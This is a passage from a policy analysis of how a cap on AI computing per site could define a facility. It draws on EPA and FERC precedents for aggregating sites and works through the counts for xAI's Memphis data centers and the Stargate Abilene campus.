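For all other industries, EPA uses proximity but sets no fixed distance. Idsal, then the acting head of its air office, wrote in 2019 that EPA would no longer consider functional links when deciding whether properties are adjacent. Contiguous properties touch, while adjacent ones may be separated by a right of way or something similar but must still be "nearby, side-by-side, or neighboring". The distance that counts as adjacent can vary by industry, and officials decide each case using the common sense notion of a plant.

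Idsal also explained why other industries did not need the shared-equipment condition. One company's oil and gas sites can be within a quarter mile of each other without any operational ties, so distance alone could group unrelated sites together. EPA thought this unlikely in most other industries. It might be more likely with data centers, since a company could own two neighboring halls and lease them to different customers for unrelated work.

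The memorandum discourages companies from switching between one source and several when it suits them. Under New Source Review, a company that modifies one part of a source can sometimes offset the added pollution with cuts elsewhere in the same source. If a company had avoided further requirements this way, Idsal advised against letting it later ask for those parts to be treated as separate sources solely because of the new interpretation. A compute cap could include a similar rule for developers who describe their buildings as one project when they apply for faster permits and as several when they report their chips.

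The National Tribal Air Association's *Draft Guidance Interpreting Adjacent Fact Sheet* (2018) criticized the draft version, warning that companies could deliberately structure projects as several minor sources to avoid the emission controls required for a major source. Moore had raised the same concern about splitting six years earlier.

EPA now directs AI developers to this guidance. Its web page *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, launched in December 2025, links to the memorandum under the heading of aggregation and adjacency. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that the memorandum could help data centers whose properties are close together but not adjacent. This could matter to xAI, whose buildings around Memphis are not all on neighboring land.

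The memorandum does not bind the state and local agencies that run their own approved programs, and those agencies issue most air permits for data centers. Two campuses with the same layout could therefore be one source in one state and two in another. Agencies also draw the boundary around turbines and backup generators, because the chips themselves emit no regulated pollutants. A cap regulator can use an air permit to see which buildings officials once treated as one plant, but the permit would be weak evidence of which computing belongs to one site.

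### The 80-megawatt limit for small power plants

The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) is a closer precedent because it limits capacity at a site. It generally requires electric utilities to buy power from small renewable plants. A plant qualifies only if its capacity, "together with any other facilities located at the same site", is no more than 80 megawatts. Congress left the definition of "the same site" to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

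A developer with 160 megawatts of wind turbines therefore has a strong reason to present them as two 80-megawatt sites, much as an AI company with 1.6 million H100e would under a cap of 1 million. The penalty for exceeding the power limit is milder, because the plant loses its benefits but may still operate.

From 1980 to 2020, FERC counted two plants as one site if they were within a mile of each other, used the same energy resource and belonged to the same person or to affiliated companies. According to Covington's *FERC Revises PURPA Rules* (2020), this one-mile rule prevented developers from getting around the limit by arbitrarily dividing one project into several. FERC could waive the rule for good cause.

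The rule was less clear about plants more than a mile apart. Stoel Rives' *FERC Confirms That Its "One-Mile" Rule is a Safe Harbor* describes a dispute over this between developers and a group of landowners and power buyers. If the rule was a safe harbor, plants more than a mile apart were always separate. If it was a rebuttable presumption, they were separate by default, but a utility could still try to prove that they were really one plant. FERC chose the safe harbor, so developers knew exactly how large a gap they had to leave.

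The notice of FERC's new rule in the Federal Register (2020) records complaints from utilities, trade groups and Idaho officials that developers put plants slightly more than a mile apart to stay below 80 megawatts. But Con Edison, a New York utility, saw little or no evidence of a problem, and the developer sPower asked how a company that obeys a clear rule could be circumventing it.

FERC conceded that such siting might not be "an everyday occurrence" but considered the possibility serious enough to act on. Since 1980, companies had also begun to build many affiliated wind and solar plants, which are modular, so a developer can divide them almost anywhere. AI campuses such as Meta's Prometheus, with its sets of tents, are similarly modular.

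### Order 872 and its three distance bands

In Order 872, issued in July 2020, FERC kept the one-mile line and added a second line at ten miles. For affiliated plants that use the same energy resource, the answer depends on which of three bands they fall in:

- At one mile or less, they are at the same site, and nobody can argue otherwise.
- At more than one but less than ten miles, FERC presumes that they are at separate sites, but others may try to rebut this.
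- At ten miles or more, they are at separate sites, and nobody can argue otherwise.

FERC measures the distance between the closest generating equipment at the two plants. A developer therefore can't increase the measured distance by buying empty land around a plant or by making the plant longer, as it could under the center-to-center method for oil and gas.

In the middle band, FERC can consider physical features, including shared infrastructure, access, land ownership or leases, permits, control systems, transformers, interconnection agreements and connections to the grid. It can also consider business arrangements, such as a common operator, buyer, lender or engineering contract, and timing, such as whether the same company built both plants within 12 months.

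Several of these factors are poor evidence that two plants are one. Solar developers objected that separately owned plants often share grid connections to save money, and that only a few maintenance companies serve some regions. Lenders often finance clearly distinct plants as a bundle. Plants may be built within a year of each other only because market conditions were good. FERC still kept all of these factors as examples of what it may consider. One of them, common ownership, cannot distinguish between cases because the test applies only to plants with the same or affiliated owners.

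A shared chip supplier or a similar opening date would be weak evidence that two AI halls belong to one site, because most large halls use Nvidia chips and many opened during the same building boom. A shared control system would be better evidence, especially if it assigns work to the chips in both halls.

FERC puts most of the burden on anyone who wants to rebut the presumption. Objectors have 30 days after the developer files for certification, and must present specific facts with supporting documents. The developer does not have to answer requests for internal records at that stage. FERC normally rules within 90 days and may take 60 more. If it does not act in time, the protest fails and the certification stands. Once FERC has confirmed a plant's status after a protest, a later objector must show that circumstances have changed.

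Here is how the old and new rules apply to two solar plants of 50 megawatts each with the same owner:

| Distance between nearest equipment | One-mile rule | Order 872 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 miles | One site of 100 MW, does not qualify | One site of 100 MW, does not qualify |
| 5 miles | Two sites of 50 MW, both qualify | Two sites of 50 MW, unless someone rebuts the presumption |
| 11 miles | Two sites of 50 MW, both qualify | Two sites of 50 MW, both qualify |

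When the plants are five miles apart, the outcome depends on the evidence. If they share a substation and a control room, were permitted together and opened four months apart, a utility would have a good case that they are one 100-megawatt site. If they opened six years apart, with separate grid connections and different customers, the presumption that they are separate sites would probably hold. Either way, the owner may have to wait several months to find out.

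If two unrelated companies own the plants, they are separate even at 0.9 miles. This keeps one company's growth from counting against its neighbor, but it also rewards clever ownership structures. NorthWestern, a utility that operates in Montana, told FERC that developers carefully avoid becoming legal affiliates. In its example, a plant's owner holds only a 5 percent voting interest in a second plant, and the two plants share a grid connection request and a collector system.

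Sales can cause the opposite problem. Borrego Solar, a developer, noted that unrelated companies often build plants a few miles apart and later sell them to the same buyer, at which point the plants may count as one site. FERC answered that buyers should check the distances before they buy. A compute cap would need a rule for such sales too, since buying a neighbor's campus could put a company over the limit even if neither campus had added any chips.

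The one-mile band also groups equipment that nobody would call a single site. Some companies own solar panels on thousands of homes. All of a company's panels within a mile of each other count together, and each new customer changes the total. FERC has had to grant waivers and let these companies update their filings quarterly. A compute cap with a similar band could combine a company's small server rooms across a city center, although their total would rarely come near 1 million H100e.

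FERC's wording measures distance from the plant that seeks certification, so the size of a site can depend on which plant the developer asks about. Suppose three affiliated 40-megawatt solar plants stand in a line, 0.9 miles apart. The middle plant has two others within a mile, for a total of 120 megawatts. Each end plant has only one within a mile, for a total of 80, because the other end plant is 1.8 miles away, in the middle band. A drafter could avoid this by adding every building within a mile of any building already in the site, but then a long enough row of halls could form one site many miles long.

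### The challenge to the ten-mile line

Nobody showed that ten miles was the right distance. Commenters told FERC that it had no evidence for the number. Terna Energy, another developer, calculated that a circle with a ten-mile radius covers more than 300 square miles, a hundred times the area of one with a one-mile radius. NorthWestern wanted a longer distance because ten miles is not far in Montana. FERC acknowledged that the exact thresholds were debatable but argued that it had to choose reasonable ones to limit disputes. In November 2020, FERC's *Qualifying Facility Rates and Requirements* (2020) answered requests for reconsideration and clarified parts of the order.

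Solar companies and environmental groups then challenged FERC's definition in court. In the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Petitioners' Opening Brief*, they argued that it conflicted with the plain meaning of "site" and that FERC had designed the ten-mile rule to disqualify more plants rather than to define a site. The Ninth Circuit upheld the definition in *Solar Energy Industries Association v. FERC* in 2023. It found that FERC should have prepared an environmental assessment, but left Order 872 in force while FERC did so.

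FERC was in a stronger position than EPA was in the Summit case because Congress had expressly given FERC the power to determine what counts as the same site, while EPA was defending a stretched reading of a word in its own regulation. Express authority has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the wording is ambiguous. If lawmakers want a regulator to set or adjust the distance in a compute cap, they should say so in the law.

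### Two AI campuses under each rule

Suppose a company owns two campuses of 600,000 H100e each and runs joint training jobs on them over dedicated fiber. The campuses share no cooling or power equipment. Under a per-site cap of 1 million H100e, they comply if counted as two sites but exceed the cap by 200,000 H100e if counted as one. The table applies each approach as if it covered computing.

| Approach | 0.9 miles | 5 miles | 11 miles |
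|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's earlier focus on functional links | One site | Probably one | Possibly one |
| Quarter-mile rule | Two sites | Two sites | Two sites |
| EPA's 2019 memorandum | Probably two | Two sites | Two sites |
| One-mile rule | One site | Two sites | Two sites |
| Order 872 | One site | Two, unless someone proves otherwise | Two sites |
| Epoch AI's 10 kilometers (6.2 miles) | One site | One site | Two sites |

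A fixed distance limit gives the most certainty, because the company can check a map before it buys land and the regulator can check the same map. But the limit is accurate only to the extent that distance indicates joint operation, and here the campuses do the same work at all three distances. Moving the second campus from 0.9 to 1.1 miles away would put it outside the one-mile rule, and the extra land and cable would cost little compared with the campus itself.

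The approach in EPA's 2019 memorandum makes it harder to avoid the cap by spacing buildings apart, because the agency has published no distance that a developer could build just beyond. It also leaves honest developers unsure whether their buildings count as one site. For two campuses 0.9 miles apart, the answer would depend largely on the local permitting agency and on what stands between the campuses.

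A test based on functional links best fits the aim of limiting training runs, if that is the cap's purpose. But these links are slow to examine, as the Summit case showed, and they can change after officials reach a decision. The American Petroleum Institute warned the Sixth Circuit that companies constantly add and remove wells, so officials would have to keep revisiting their findings. An AI company can disconnect a fiber link much faster than a gas company can remove a well, and can reconnect it after an inspection.

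FERC's bands limit the slow inquiry to cases where distance alone is a poor guide. They would still treat the two campuses 11 miles apart as separate sites, and the one- and ten-mile thresholds were set for power plants, so a drafter would need separate reasons to use them for computing. FERC's presumption that plants in the middle band are separate sites may also work less well under a compute cap. Utilities have a reason to watch for split power plants because they have to buy the electricity, and they learn about a plant when they connect it. Nobody has a similar reason to check whether two AI campuses five miles apart train the same model, and the evidence is mostly inside the company's network. A regulator that copied FERC's presumption would have to find such cases itself. It could instead presume that commonly owned campuses in the middle band are one site and let the company prove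 that they run separately.

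## Are xAI's buildings around Memphis one facility or several?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has built or announced six data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, along with a gas-fired power plant that supplies several of them. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and the AI business now goes by the name SpaceXAI. The number of facilities depends on who is counting. Epoch AI has two entries, a local newspaper listed five data centers in September 2026, and SpaceX put all its Memphis-area sites under one heading in a securities filing.

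Most distance rules would treat the buildings near the Tennessee-Mississippi line as one facility and the original data center, Colossus 1, as another. The two newest sites, Gun Range and Spam, are harder to classify. They are due to hold nearly as much computing capacity as Epoch AI attributed to all of Colossus 2 in August.

### Six data centers and a power plant

Most of the addresses below come from Strebig's *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Memphis Commercial Appeal, 2026). The chip counts are Musk's plans as reported in ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites Datacenter Dynamics.

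| Site | Address | State | Planned chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, Memphis | Tennessee | Already running |
| Macrohard (Colossus 2) | 5420 Tulane Road, Memphis | Tennessee | 330,000 |
| Minihard (Colossus 2) | 5414 Tulane Road, Memphis | Tennessee | 220,000 |
| Macrohardrr (Colossus 2) | 2400 Stateline Road, Southaven | Mississippi | 220,000 |
| Gun Range (Colossus 2) | 8425 Tulane Road, Southaven | Mississippi | 420,000 together with Spam |
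| Spam (Colossus 2) | Southaven | Mississippi | See Gun Range |
| Gas plant | 2875 Stanton Road South, Southaven | Mississippi | None |

Macrohardrr is a converted warehouse. Gun Range was a police and fire training ground, and Spam takes its name from the canned meat once stored there. Harress (2026) reported in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that Musk expected Gun Range to start running by the end of November 2026 and Spam in December. Harress asked SpaceXAI, eight Southaven officials and the state environmental regulator to confirm the plans for Spam, but none did.

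The buildings' names don't reliably show which ones belong to the same facility. SpaceX lists the Stateline Road building under Colossus 2, but the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the gas plant, calls it Colossus 3. A cap that relied on a company's own names would let the company create a new facility by choosing a new name.

Property records are not much more stable. On September 1, Southaven's officials approved a plan to combine two parcels at the Gun Range site. Strebig puts the site at 51 acres, while ServerNews puts it at 22.6 hectares (about 56 acres). If the cap applied to each parcel, merging or dividing parcels would change the number of facilities.

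### Who owns the sites

Several legal entities hold the land. CTC Property LLC began leasing the Colossus 1 site in March 2024, according to the complaint. SpaceX later bought the flagship Memphis data center (CoStar, *Musk’s rocket firm buys flagship Memphis data center for AI projects*). An affiliate, named as CTC Properties in Baxtel's trade listing *xAI*, bought the Tulane Road warehouse and two neighboring plots, 100 acres in all. MZX Tech LLC, a Wyoming company, acquired the gas plant's land in July 2025. It later received the Gun Range land from Southaven in exchange for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million.

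The complaint describes both CTC Property and MZX Tech as wholly owned subsidiaries of xAI, so a test of common control would group their sites. A test based only on the names on the deeds would separate them.

The NAACP also had to show that xAI itself operated the gas plant. Its evidence included the fact that Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, was also an authorized signatory for MZX Tech. In July 2025, Mayo wrote to Mississippi's regulator on xAI's behalf about plans for "our property in DeSoto County", the county that includes Southaven. According to the complaint, xAI also set the plant's construction schedule, and a senior xAI employee made decisions about environmental compliance. A cap regulator could look for similar emails and signing authority, which can establish control even when a subsidiary owns the land.

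### How far apart the sites are

According to the complaint, the gas plant is about 0.8 miles from the Stateline Road building, about 1 mile from the main Colossus 2 building and less than ten miles from Colossus 1. The Stateline Road building adjoins Colossus 2, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025), which relied on a report in The Information. Trade listings put most of the buildings within about a mile of one another and Colossus 1 about 8.4 miles away.

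These figures are good enough to separate Colossus 1 from the rest under a 10-kilometer rule, since the distance would have to be off by more than a quarter to change the answer. They are less useful for short distances. The gas plant occupies 114 acres, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. A square plot of that size is about 0.4 miles wide, so measuring from the other side of it could change a distance of 0.8 miles considerably.

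Gun Range is directly across from the gas plant. The gap between the two data centers is probably about half a mile if Gun Range is on the side nearer the Stateline Road building, but could be about 1.2 miles if it is on the far side. These are rough estimates based on plot sizes, and a regulator would need a survey before applying a one-mile rule.

### SpaceX's "coherent" cluster

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1 before the company sold shares to the public, contains evidence for both one facility and several. The property list has a single entry for "Memphis, Tennessee and Southaven, Mississippi", where SpaceX says it operates a "cluster of high-density data centers". In that entry, SpaceX describes Colossus 1 as a "campus" on Paul R. Lowry Road and Colossus 2 as "facilities", in the plural, on Tulane Road and Stateline Road. Musk had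 not yet announced Gun Range or Spam when SpaceX filed the amendment.

SpaceX also says that xAI was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", and that Colossus 1 and 2 together provide about 1.0 gigawatt of compute power. "Coherent" suggests that the chips can work together on one task. If the cluster includes both locations, they might count as one facility under a connection test, despite the distance between them.

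The power figures partly support that reading. SpaceX lists a first cluster of 210 megawatts at Colossus 2, a second of 220 megawatts and a coming expansion of more than 400. The total of about 830 megawatts would be short of a gigawatt, but adding Colossus 1 would take it past that. However, "gigawatt-scale" may be a loose description of Colossus 2 alone, and SpaceX's account of the two data centers mentions high-speed networking but doesn't describe a link between them.

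The customers, however, suggest that the locations are separate facilities. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. A few weeks later, SpaceX wrote that it was training its own next models, including Grok 5, at Colossus 2. Two competitors are unlikely to share a training run, so a test based on actual use would probably have counted the locations as separate facilities by June, even if a fast link connected them. Anthropic then began using part of Colossus 2 as well, which made it conceivable again that one workload could span both locations.

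A regulator could still use the filing as evidence. A company that tells investors it has one coherent cluster would have to explain why the same machines are separate facilities under a cap. But companies choose such words to impress investors, and the regulator would need network diagrams and job records to find out what "coherent" meant in practice.

Epoch AI lists the two locations separately. It estimates 276,000 H100e and 340 megawatts of IT power at Colossus 1. Its *Colossus 2* gives 1,112,000 H100e and 946 megawatts for the second site as of August 2026. The estimates total 1,388,000 H100e and 1,286 megawatts. Epoch AI's megawatts are not directly comparable with those in SpaceX's filing, because Epoch AI interprets the filing's "compute power" as the power of the AI servers alone.

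### How much Gun Range and Spam would add

Most of the planned chips belong to Nvidia's GB300 generation. Epoch AI credits a cluster of 110,000 of them with 278,000 H100e, which gives the conversion:

278,000 ÷ 110,000 ≈ 2.527 H100e per chip

420,000 chips × 2.527 ≈ 1,061,000 H100e

Adding this to Epoch AI's August figure raises Colossus 2's total from 1,112,000 to about 2,173,000 H100e, an increase of 95 percent. Colossus 2 would then exceed a cap of 1 million H100e by about 1,173,000 instead of 112,000.

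The conversion assumes that "420,000 GB300" means 420,000 individual GPUs. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs and a conventional processor, so if the figure counts modules, the result would double. SpaceX's figures are more consistent with individual GPUs, because 220 megawatts for 110,000 "GB300 processors" is 2 kilowatts each, which is plausible for one GPU and its share of the server. A cap should state which unit companies must report.

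Musk's plans for the whole of Colossus 2 add up to 1.19 million chips, or about 3,007,000 H100e by the same conversion. The first three buildings account for 1,946,000 H100e of that. Epoch AI projects 1,824,000 H100e, about 6 percent less, for early 2027, when it expects a third building to be complete. Musk's dates deserve caution because, according to ServerNews, satellite images showed enough cooling for only 350 megawatts when he said xAI had launched 1 gigawatt at Colossus 2.

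It is also unclear which buildings were already operating in the summer. Hardiman wrote in August, in *SpaceXAI could have a lot more data centers this time next year*, that the company operated four data centers in the region. In September, Strebig listed only two as operational, Colossus 1 and Macrohard. Epoch AI's August estimate corresponds to 440,000 chips at Colossus 2, 110,000 more than Musk planned for Macrohard. If both figures are right, at least one building that Strebig listed as under construction already had chips running.

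Builders may install chips in one hall and switch them on while the hall next door is still under construction, so a regulator who counted only finished buildings could miss more than 100,000 chips.

### The count under four distance rules

If Gun Range and Spam open as planned, the total for the existing Colossus 2 buildings changes under each rule as follows, starting from Epoch AI's August figure. None of the four rules adds Colossus 1.

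| Rule | New sites included | Total H100e | Excess over 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence line | Neither | 1,112,000 | 112,000 |
| Quarter mile | Probably neither | 1,112,000 | 112,000 |
| One mile | Probably Gun Range, possibly Spam | Up to 2,173,000 | Up to 1,173,000 |
| 10 kilometers | Both | 2,173,000 | 1,173,000 |

Under a fence-line rule, the regulator counts everything on one continuous piece of land. The first row assumes this includes the adjoining buildings on both sides of the state line. If a fence between Macrohard and the Stateline Road building were enough to separate them, and Macrohard were counted alone, its planned 330,000 chips would equal 834,000 H100e and it would comply. Including Minihard, apparently next door on Tulane Road, would raise the total to 1,390,000 H100e.

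Whether the Tulane Road warehouse is within a quarter mile (1,320 feet) of the building next door depends on whether the distance is measured between their centers or their walls. The warehouse has about a million square feet of floor space, so it would be about 1,000 feet wide if it were square. With rows of cooling equipment beside it, its center could easily be more than a quarter mile from the center of the other building. If the distance is measured from wall to wall, the two would probably count together. The gas plant might satisfy the rule's shared-equipment condition if it supplied both buildings.

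Under either of the two narrower rules, Gun Range and Spam would be new facilities, each with its own cap. Musk has given only a combined figure of 420,000 chips for the two sites, and both would comply unless one received more than about 396,000 of them. SpaceXAI could therefore nearly double the computing capacity of Colossus 2 without adding to the part that already exceeds the cap.

A one-mile rule is the most open to dispute. Gun Range may be just inside or just outside the one-mile limit, and Spam's distance from the other buildings is harder to establish without a confirmed address. The result could also depend on whether the regulator measures from the main building on Tulane Road or from the nearest building already in the facility.

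With a 10-kilometer limit, these details hardly matter. Both new sites are in Southaven and belong to a development that straddles the state line, so they are almost certainly close enough. Colossus 1 is about 13.5 kilometers away, so it remains outside. Under FERC's ten-mile limit for power plants, someone could argue that it belongs with the others, and including it would raise the total to about 2,449,000 H100e.

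The new sites' purposes could further complicate the count. Musk plans to use Gun Range for training and Spam for inference (running finished models for users), so a cap on training clusters might exclude Spam. But both sites are due to receive the same kind of chip, and an operator can switch chips between training and inference much faster than it can move a building.

### What the state line changes

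A national cap could ignore the border between Tennessee and Mississippi. If each state had its own cap of 1 million H100e and counted only the chips on its own side, Musk's plans for Colossus 2 would divide as follows:

| State | Buildings | Planned chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Macrohard and Minihard | 550,000 | 1,390,000 |
| Mississippi | Macrohardrr, Gun Range and Spam | 640,000 | 1,617,000 |

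If each state counted all the buildings on its side of the border together, both groups would exceed the cap, but the company would still get a second allowance of 1 million H100e. Its total excess would be about 1,007,000 H100e, compared with 2,007,000 if one national regulator counted all five buildings together.

Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have put its turbines in Mississippi to get faster approval. Because the turbines were there, Mississippi's regulator handled them, while the main data center they supplied was in another state. State regulators applying a compute cap would need an agreement to share records and to settle which of them must order a reduction.

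### Is the power plant part of the facility?

The connection between the gas plant and Colossus 2 is unusually strong. SpaceX wrote in June that Colossus 2 could run entirely on its own "behind-the-meter" plant, meaning the power reaches the data center without passing through a utility's meter. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reported that Colossus 2 had no utility power, unlike Colossus 1. Strebig expects the plant to also supply future data centers on both sides of the border.

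Colossus 2 is therefore a real example of a site that a test based on grid connections, such as NERC's, could miss.

The plant contains no AI chips, so including it would not directly add to the compute counted under a cap measured in H100e. But including it could bring other buildings into the facility. Suppose the law adds any commonly owned property within a mile of one already in the facility. The plant is about 0.8 miles from the Stateline Road building, and Gun Range is across from the plant. Gun Range would then belong to the facility even if it were 1.2 miles from the nearest existing data center. A drafter could prevent this by measuring only between buildings that contain AI hardware.

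Under Utah's draft definition, the plant could also connect buildings by supplying power to all of them. Macrohard and the Stateline Road building would probably count as one facility if the company ran them as an integrated system on the plant's power, even though the plant itself is not a data center.

But the plant may not be able to power every building for long. Mississippi's permit allows 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1,200 megawatts. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2.15 kilowatts of IT power per chip at Colossus 2, so the 420,000 chips at Gun Range and Spam would need about 903 megawatts. Adding the 946 megawatts already there brings the total to 1,849 megawatts, not counting cooling. The company would need more generation or grid power. A test based on common power would then have to specify how much power each building must take from the shared source.

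### How the regulator and the NAACP drew the plant's boundary

Mississippi's regulator has treated the plant separately from the data centers it supplies. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025) refers to the "separate standalone" MZX Tech project. The phrase is weak evidence about the boundary, because the letter addressed whether turbines on trailers needed permits. The department decided they did not if they stayed mobile and left within twelve months.

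In March 2026 the state approved the 41 permanent turbines, with a limit of about 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Before the approval, the Mississippi Free Press explained that the plant needed a major-source permit because of emissions at its own site. The threshold is 250 tons, according to the complaint, so officials did not have to count any equipment at the data centers to reach it.

The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* from July 2026 uses the same narrow boundary, calling the property where MZX Tech operated 69 temporary turbines the "Stanton Road Facility". In October the department sought about $6.1 million in penalties over stormwater permits for construction at three MZX Tech sites, according to ServerNews. These decisions divide the company's land for particular permits, so a cap regulator shouldn't read them as findings about which chips work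 together.

The NAACP chose a narrow boundary too, although it was suing over missing permits. In its complaint, it describes the plant as part of xAI's "data center footprint" and says that the plant powers Colossus 2, but it counts only the plant as the "stationary source" in its legal claims. It estimates that the 27 temporary turbines then at the plant could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a major source. Adding the data centers would not have made the plant more clearly a major source, and it would have given xAI another point to dispute. The judge denied xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30, 2026, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent the NAACP.

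No regulator appears to have ruled on whether the plant and the data centers are one source under federal air law. They have the same parent company, which would satisfy EPA's condition of common control. But power plants and data centers ordinarily have different industry codes, which would count against combining them unless officials treated the plant as a supporting part of the data center. Under EPA's 2019 memorandum, connecting power lines also would not make sites 0.8 or 1 mile apart adjacent.

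The case for adjacency is stronger for Gun Range, which is directly across from the plant. Air regulators could find that the plant is adjacent to Gun Range, a data center that opened more than a year after the plant's first turbines arrived, but not to the data center those turbines were there to supply.

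## Do separately owned halls on shared land count together?

The Memphis sites all have the same parent company, so a common-control test treats them alike. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, different companies own the land, the buildings and the chips, and another company uses the chips. A second campus next door will have the same landowner and developer but a different chip owner. Whether the two campuses are one facility therefore depends mainly on which company's control counts under the law.

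### Who does what at Abilene

Lancium, an energy infrastructure company, owns the land and electrical infrastructure, according to Baxtel's trade listing *Lancium*. Crusoe, a data center developer, leases land from Lancium and builds the halls. Crusoe (2024) announced that it would own and develop the data center, and that Lancium's services include land, site engineering and the power connection. Norton Rose Fulbright, the law firm that negotiated the ground lease, reports that each building will be able to run up to 100,000 GPUs on a single network.

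According to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, Crusoe leases the first eight buildings to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI. Oracle also owns the chips. Data Center Dynamics reports that Oracle originally planned to lease the first two buildings from Crusoe and sublease them to Microsoft for OpenAI's use.

The money comes from several other companies. Sacra, a research firm, lists $9.6 billion of debt from JPMorgan and $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl. It also lists a 15-year lease. Lancium raised a separate $600 million of debt for its part of the work, according to JSA.

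The financier is the easiest role to rule out as the basis for a count. A large bank lends to many competing data centers, so counting by lender would group sites that have nothing else in common. A regulator might still want to read the financing agreements, because they can give a lender the right to take over a building after a default, or give an equity partner a veto over major changes.

### The count in November 2026

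Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives the building sequence. Each building adds about 127,000 H100e and 103 megawatts of IT power.

| Buildings | Operating from | Running total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 2025 | 127,000 |
| 2 | December 2025 | 255,000 |
| 3 and 4 | May 2026 | 509,000 |
| 5 and 6 | September 2026 | 764,000 |
| 7 and 8 | November 2026 | 1,019,000 |

The campus exceeds a cap of 1 million H100e by only 19,000 with all eight buildings, and would hold about 892,000 with seven. The date for the last two buildings is also the least certain. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six buildings to the customer, but gave no date for the others. Epoch AI estimated early November, based on satellite images and the time an earlier building had taken. With only the six buildings Oracle has confirmed, the campus was still about 236,000 H100e below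 the cap.

A regulator would count 1,019,000 H100e for these eight buildings whether it grouped them by landowner, developer, chip owner or user, because each role belongs to one company across all eight.

### Adding Microsoft's two buildings

Crusoe (2026) announced in March two more buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant next to the existing campus, to support Microsoft's AI work. Each building is designed for 336 megawatts of IT power. Crusoe called the project a "new, dedicated" campus, but in the same announcement it counted the two campuses together as a "full Abilene site" of about 2.1 gigawatts.

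The two buildings had no computing capacity in 2026. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) projects 738,000 H100e when the first opens in September 2027 and a combined 1,481,000 when the second opens that November. Together they would have about 45 percent more capacity than the eight older buildings while using less IT power (672 megawatts against 824), because Epoch AI expects them to have newer Nvidia chips. The projection depends on that guess and on completion dates in regulatory filings.

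If nothing changes at the first campus, the count by late 2027 would be as follows:

| Count by | November 2026 (H100e) | Projected for late 2027 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Lancium 1,019,000 | Lancium 2,500,000 |
| Developer | Crusoe 1,019,000 | Crusoe 2,500,000 |
| Chip owner | Oracle 1,019,000 | Oracle 1,019,000 and Microsoft 1,481,000 |
| User | OpenAI 1,019,000 | OpenAI 1,019,000 and probably Microsoft 1,481,000 |

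With a cap of 1 million H100e, there is a violation whether the campuses count as one facility or two. The excess is 1,500,000 H100e if they are one and 500,000 if they are two, because the second facility gets its own allowance. With a cap of 1.5 million, the choice would decide whether there is a violation. Oracle and Microsoft would each comply if counted separately, but the combined site would be 1 million over.

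The names in the last two rows resulted from commercial negotiations. CoStar News' *Microsoft joins tech giant rivals betting on West Texas* reports that Oracle and OpenAI negotiated for the two expansion buildings but chose not to go ahead. Epoch AI notes reported interest from Nvidia and Meta before Microsoft took the site. If Oracle and OpenAI had signed, all four counts would be 2,500,000 H100e for the same ten buildings.

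The user can also change without any construction. If Microsoft rented the new halls to OpenAI, the count by user would rise to 2,500,000 while the count by chip owner stayed the same. In *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Epoch AI expects SoftBank to own the hardware at two of the other Stargate sites and Oracle to own it at the rest, all for OpenAI's workloads. If SoftBank and Oracle each owned half of the chips on one campus, a count by chip owner would treat the campus as two facilities, even though OpenAI used both.

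Microsoft also owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026). A law that presumed control at 25 percent would treat the two users as one company group and add their halls together, but a law that required a majority stake, or actual power over OpenAI's decisions, probably would not. The stake wouldn't affect a count by chip owner, because it is in OpenAI rather than Oracle.

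### Ten data centers, one data center or two

Three Texas agencies keep records of Abilene, and each set suggests a different unit. The Texas Comptroller's *Data Centers in Texas*, a register of projects for a state tax exemption, has ten entries for the "Lancium Abilene Clean Campus", apparently one for each building. The company Abilene DC 1 appears as an owner in the first two entries, and the next six each name a different company, from Abilene DC 3 to Abilene DC 8.

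If the cap applied to each registered owner, the largest group at the first campus would be Buildings 1 and 2, with 255,000 H100e. Oracle could fill the whole campus without coming near the limit. The two newest entries are harder to separate by owner, because Abilene DC 9 appears as an owner of both the ninth and the tenth data center, which could put all 1,481,000 H100e under one owner.

The register has no fixed unit for an entry. One entry for Microsoft in San Antonio covers buildings 80 to 85, and another, for a campus in Hutto, combines two building owners. As with the White House order on permits, companies registering for a tax benefit have had no reason to make their sites look small.

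The second agency is the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (TDLR), which reviews new buildings for accessibility. TDLR's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists Building 9 as the ninth data center on the "existing developed site", and the entry for Building 10 continues the numbering. TDLR gives the address of both as 617 FM 2404, but puts Building 3 at 615. It also lists a "campus central core building" of about 126,000 square feet planned at 617. If that building held network equipment for all ten halls, it would be good evidence that they are one facility, but it may serve only Microsoft's two.

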